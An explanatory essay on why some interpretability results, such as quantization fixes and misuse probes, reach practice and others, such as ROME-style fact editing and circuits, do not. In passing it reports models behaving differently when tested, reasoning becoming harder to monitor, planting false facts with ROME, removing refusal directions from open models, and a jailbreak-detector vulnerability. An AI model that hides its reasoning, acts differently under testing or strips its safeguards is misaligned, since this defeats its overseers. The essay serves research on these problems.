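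Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. This method leaves the weights unchanged and requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but neither it nor ROME handled all the consequences of an edit.

### Damage from repeated edits

A company that used editing to keep a model current would have to edit it repeatedly. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) simulated this in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They drew four sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and inserted each set into a model one fact at a time.

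Repeated editing with ROME damaged the model in two stages. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Then, between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled the model. It lost almost all the inserted facts, few new edits succeeded, and it failed at the other tasks. Such disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. Editing with MEMIT caused both stages too.

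Part of the problem was a bug in ROME's code that made it compute keys inconsistently. A corrected version, R-ROME, was available by the time of the most thorough re-evaluation, in 2025.

### Editing under realistic conditions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated model editing by testing whether it could correct a model's real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, inserted the right answers to those a model had got wrong, and asked those questions again. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with around 96% on the usual tests.

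The usual tests made the task much easier. They fed the model the correct earlier words of the answer at each step, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one by one. The table shows the effect on ROME's results for 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b.

| Test conditions, each added to those above | ROME's score |
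|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| A language model judges the answer, with no partial credit | 78.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

The last change lowered scores the most because edited models often kept writing after giving the right answer. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st" but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

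The researchers then made 1,000 edits in a row. In the table, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store new facts in modules added to the model. All results are for Llama-2-7b-chat, and those for ROME use its corrected version.

| Method | Correct after a single edit | Correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
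| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

For a single edit, ROME did much better than the headline average of 38.5%, but so did fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, no method had both taught the model the new answers and preserved the old ones. MEMIT did better when it applied all the edits in one batch, as its designers intended, but no method reached 30% on 1,000 edits in the batch tests, which used Llama-3-8b.

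### Missing evidence of use

The papers that introduced ROME and MEMIT don't name a production system that uses either method, and neither do Yang and colleagues. *Moir* (July 2026), a paper on reducing the damage from edits, still describes editing as a "research demonstration" that has yet to become a reliable way to maintain models. A company could be editing facts without saying so, but the method remains at the demonstrated level until a developer reports doing so.

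Developers can also keep answers current without editing weights. A search tool or a system that retrieves relevant documents can put the current fact in the prompt. Someone can correct that fact by changing a document, and the correction works with any model. Further training can add large amounts of new material at once. The editing studies don't measure how much developers rely on each of these methods in 2026, but the "Imagine that" experiment suggests why text in the prompt is hard to improve on.

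Removing knowledge is harder than updating it, because the model must not reveal the old fact under any wording. Edits like ROME's are poorly suited to this, as the prompt about Paris showed. Alternatives include unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain information, and filtering that information out of the training data beforehand.

ROME shows that a method can be cheap and convenient and still not be adopted. Anyone with one suitable graphics card could run it, and benchmarks made it easy to publish improvements. But those benchmarks tested isolated edits under artificial conditions, while a developer needs thousands of corrections that hold when questions are rephrased, agree with one another and leave the model's other abilities intact. People do change weights to remove refusals, but that alters one general behaviour instead of many separate facts.

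### The case for weight editing

ROME is best defended as an experiment. Meng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they intended it for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. Zhang and colleagues claim more for weight editing, which they include in a "practical engineering toolkit". Editing also has an advantage over retrieval, because the new fact takes up no prompt space and needs no search when the model runs.

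Newer methods address some of the earlier failures. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, restricts each change to directions that should leave existing knowledge alone. *Moir* found that this protection depends on the text used to estimate those directions. With the usual Wikipedia sample, 5,000 or fewer AlphaEdit changes in specialised subjects cut a Qwen-3 model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 0.2%. With the model's own generated text, the score was 56.6%. *Moir* attributes the difference to later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, which moves its activations away from those that raw text used to produce.

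Other work extends editing to new models and tasks. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) adapts direct weight updates to mixture-of-experts models. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) targets realistic question answering, including multi-step questions. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a more basic objection that neither paper answers. Editing, like an adversarial attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, so it may exploit a hidden shortcut without giving the model knowledge it can use elsewhere.

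Editing may suit small, specialised uses better than general updates. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) proposes it for systems that recommend software services, whose details change often. Editing research may also matter for security, because someone could use ROME to plant a false fact in an open model before sharing it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal which layer was edited. For any deployment, *MetaKE* (2026) recommends keeping a record of every edit, testing unrelated facts afterwards and restricting who can make changes.

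## Why some results spread and others did not

Editing a fact in a model takes seconds, the code is free, and outdated facts are a problem, but no developer has said that it edits facts in a product. Hugging Face almost immediately adopted LLM.int8(), the first quantization method built around outliers, even though it usually made models slower. Interpretability researchers disagree about why some results are adopted and others are not, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed what they work on because of their answers.

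### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious work had made, including its own. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a "proxy task" on today's models that shows whether a method helps. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model.

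The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designs a new method only when those fail. Researchers can follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they have to look for a task that would confirm what they think they've found.

This advice comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to make their reconstructions more accurate. Nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be, or what a better one would make possible. Nanda admits in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year. The team learned much more once it tested SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests and compared them with linear probes.

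The team's other main example is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A vector made from a single pair of prompts was enough, and SAEs did no better. Nanda says years of ambitious reverse engineering contributed essentially nothing to this result.

The example is weaker than the team makes it sound, because the misalignment rate of roughly 8% that the post cites came from the worst setting Anthropic tried.

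According to the post, complete reverse engineering still looks far away, partly because the errors in SAE reconstructions show no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate for missing parts, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. A model working as an agent reads its own output and calls tools over many turns, which leaves far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would score well on a benchmark but miss real deception. The usual benchmarks for fact editing had a similar problem.

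### Anthropic's change of strategy

A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly worked on breaking models into components and describing how the components interact. It now favours research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had required only that its work be useful within about ten years.

Google DeepMind's team gives reasons that mostly concern how researchers can avoid fooling themselves, while Lindsey's reasons mostly concern how models have changed. Lindsey argues that models now misbehave in ways that need investigating, and that their written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

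Reading what a model writes takes little effort, so a tool that reads activations is worth using only if it finds something the text leaves out. If the text becomes less informative, the same tool could become more useful even if it doesn't improve.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team still does some basic research, including on how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations.

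Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in an earlier essay that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Anthropic's probes have greatly reduced the compute needed to detect jailbreaks, but attackers still found a serious vulnerability in the system that uses them.

### The case for complete understanding

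In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal of understanding a model's mechanisms. Gao argues that this understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on inside the model, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of several simple algorithmic tasks, the researchers cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. Larger and sparser models were more capable and had simpler circuits. This is encouraging, because circuits could have become more tangled as models improved. But the researchers chose the tasks for their simplicity, and the method works only on models trained this way. Google DeepMind's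 team sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

Cammarata argues most directly that early tools led people to misjudge the field. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated how understandable a small model's neurons were on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median was 0. Cammarata now finds that most neurons in modern models have one main job, including in Kimi K3, which is far larger than the 2023 model. If the 2023 result was mostly due to poor tools, the current pessimism about circuits might be mostly due to them as well. However, a clear description of each neuron isn't enough for an engineer to know what to change, and a single token can depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons.

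Other defenders want guarantees. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a forum discussion, suggests that complete understanding could let people be sure that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and raises the question of what comparable benefit the pragmatic approach could offer. No tool now in use and no published circuit provides anything close to that assurance. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview, Nanda once shared this ambition but now sees no path to understanding AI systems that deeply and reliably.

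In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, someone addressed as Richard wrote that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to plan. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Quantization fits the second view, since people who wanted to run models cheaply looked for what was stopping them. Induction heads are closer to Richard's description. Researchers found them while trying to understand small models, and Mamba's designers later drew on the idea for a task to test their architecture.

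*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach selects research. Interpretability methods have to beat ordinary methods on the same tasks, despite having drawbacks that ordinary methods don't. This favors work that scores well, which may not be the work that explains anything. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which doesn't show which part of an activation produced a description and may describe thoughts the model didn't have. Both criticisms are fair, but an NLA's descriptions still helped Anthropic find faulty training examples.

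Much of this dispute depends on whether partial understanding is useful. Google DeepMind's team thinks it is, and says ambitious projects should also have to show results on practical tasks. Someone who wants a guarantee might expect very little benefit until the explanation is almost complete. In that case, a lack of tools today is weak evidence against the goal, but it is also hard to tell whether the research is getting closer to it.

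A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggested that every small set of inputs might have a mechanistic explanation, even if no single explanation covers all inputs. The circuits found so far are compatible with this, because each describes how a model handles a narrow kind of prompt. If so, local explanations could still help someone investigate an incident, but they could not guarantee how the model would behave on all inputs.

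### Seven factors tested against the cases

Researchers' explanations and the cases suggest seven factors that might help a finding spread. For each factor, the table gives one case that supports it and one that is hard to reconcile with it.

| Factor | Case that supports it | Case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers already had the problem and knew what it cost | Outliers: large models took too much memory in 16 bits and failed in 8 | Fact editing: outdated facts are a familiar problem, but editing isn't used |
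| The method beat a simpler alternative | Misuse probes: they were nearly as accurate as a language model and far cheaper | NLAs: Anthropic used one to measure test awareness without showing that a probe would do worse |
| It costs little to run | Refusal removal: a small one-time cost and nothing afterwards | Fact editing: also a small one-time cost and nothing afterwards |
| The same finding holds across models | Attention sinks: they appeared in every model family first tested | Induction heads: they formed in every multi-layer model studied, but no tool came directly from them |
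| It fits existing software | SmoothQuant: its scaling can be merged into the model's weights | Misuse probes: inference engines make them awkward to run, but companies use them |
| Users have access to the weights | Refusal removal: anyone can modify an open model | The indirect-object circuit: anyone can download GPT-2 small, but the circuit has no practical use |
| Nobody needs a full explanation | Outliers: libraries handled them years before researchers could say how they form | Attention sinks: the fix depended on explaining why window attention failed |

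Fact editing does well on almost every factor, and it beat fine-tuning on its original benchmark. Its weakness was that putting the new fact in the prompt is simpler, and the benchmark did not include that alternative.

How a method compared with a simpler alternative therefore explains more of the cases than any other factor. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting known concepts and worse than prompting at steering. StreamingLLM was far faster than recomputing the window, and removing the refusal direction was cheaper than fine-tuning on harmful answers. Circuits mostly had no alternative to be compared with, because nobody had an engineering task for them. This explanation is close to saying that people use methods that work better than the alternatives. It is still useful because researchers can make the comparison before they spend years on a method, provided they choose the alternative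 an engineer would use.

Engineers may adopt a method even if it is slow or needs a lot of compute. LLM.int8() was slow, but people used it because it let them run models that otherwise wouldn't fit in memory. NLAs take a lot of compute, but they are practical for audits, which sample only a few activations from each response. The work needed to discover a result may also affect whether it spreads. Zhang and colleagues note that ranking activations by size requires no training, while testing components by intervention takes more compute with every component tested. Researchers can easily find outliers by size, but to map the indirect-object circuit they had to trace information along many separate routes.

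Access to a model's weights affects who adopts a finding more than whether anyone adopts it. For example, hobbyists can remove refusals from open-weight models but can't run a probe on Gemini.

Engineers seem to need only enough explanation to identify what to change. They dealt with outliers and attention sinks without knowing how training had produced either.

An eighth factor may be whether the finding leads to one change that works for every input. Keeping the first four tokens is a single rule, and removing the refusal direction is a single edit. Fact editing needs a separate change for each fact, and the changes interfere with one another. An SAE may have millions of features, and someone has to decide which of them matter. This factor separates the cases well, but it was chosen after the outcomes were known, so new cases would be a better test. Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in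 128 ways, and there are only eight cases, so several explanations would fit them.

### How much credit the field deserves

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Chris Potts of Stanford University disputes the claim that interpretability has produced no major innovations, saying there are many examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of examining an image classifier to design a better one. Induction heads led to improvements in H3 and BASED, two alternatives to the standard transformer. Researchers also improved image models after discovering register tokens, which are extra tokens that carry no part of the image.

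These examples support the claim that looking inside networks has helped engineers. Whether mechanistic interpretability deserves the credit depends on how the term is defined, since the 2013 work predates its first public use by seven years. The same question of definition applies to the five lines of work that have reached practice. The table shows how they do on four tests, and leaves out SAEs because their record is mixed.

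| Line of work | Examines a model's internals | Tests causes by intervention | Explains the algorithm | Came from interpretability researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier activations | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| Attention sinks | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Refusal direction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misuse probes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Steering and activation-to-text translation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

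Under the broadest definition, any study of a model's internals counts as mechanistic interpretability, and the field has five successes. Requiring causal tests excludes misuse probes and leaves four. If a success must translate the network's computation into an algorithm people can understand, only attention sinks come close, and that explanation covers one behavior of attention heads rather than a whole computation. Counting by who did the work gives two clear successes, with probes as a partial third.

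*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, says that the team's new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the steering of Sonnet 4.5 wasn't either. But it says interpretability researchers were the best people to do the steering, because they have learned to work with a model's internals. This credits the researchers' skills rather than any particular discovery about how models compute.

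Defenders can reply that the field contributed causal tests and better ideas about what to probe for. Without causal tests, Arditi and colleagues would have had a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones but no reason to expect that removing it would stop refusals. The random-vector controls were just as important to the Sonnet 4.5 result. The argument is weaker for quantization. Dettmers and colleagues set the outliers to zero and measured the damage, but disabling part of a system to see what breaks is a common technique that efficiency researchers could have used without interpretability.

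Mechanistic interpretability contributed to probes mainly through the choice of targets such as deception, and this contribution mattered less for misuse monitors. Sharkey and colleagues cover probes in their review of the field but separate them from reverse engineering, partly because a probe detects correlations.

It is therefore reasonable to credit interpretability research with the refusal direction and the tools Anthropic uses in audits, and partly with probes. The two groups of findings that changed the most widely used software came mainly from people trying to make models cheaper to run.

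### Delays and unpublished results

Some findings may need more time. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and Google DeepMind announced their use in Gemini ten years later. For most of that period, there was no widely used chatbot to monitor. Nanda makes a similar point about steering against test awareness, which researchers could study properly only once models began to recognise tests. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier online debate, one participant said the field "isn't currently useful" but might slowly become so.

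The field is also small. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering full time. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because the best-known work on induction heads and fact editing is older than the discovery of attention sinks, which reached inference libraries within months. Circuits may become useful later, for example if AI agents can do the analysis cheaply, but nobody can know this in advance.

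The published evidence probably overstates how much more widely efficiency findings have been adopted than findings used in monitors. Anyone can check whether an inference library supports AWQ, because the code is public, but companies have good reasons to say little about their monitors, since the details could help attackers.

Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in OpenAI's 51-page report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR's report has none either. Perhaps nobody examined the model's internals, or perhaps OpenAI did but chose not to describe the work. METR says the model was unavailable even to OpenAI's researchers, which makes the first explanation more likely, at least for the later investigation.

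Vendors have the opposite incentive. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks suggest commercial interest but don't show that OpenAI uses the research. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading labs' models, whose architectures are not public.

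Some published findings may also be wrong. Méloux and colleagues compare interpretability to brain imaging. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. An SAE creates the same risk. If it has 131,000 features and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing to track some behaviour by accident, about 131 will. Interventions such as steering can rule out many of these false leads.

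The main results that did not spread are real, even if they have little practical use. Other researchers have recovered much of the indirect-object circuit automatically and repeated the early fact edits.

Failed attempts inside companies are the hardest to count. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Nanda for publicly explaining the change of strategy and wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." A company that tried fact editing or SAE monitors and abandoned them would have little reason to publish the result, and other engineers might then repeat the experiment.
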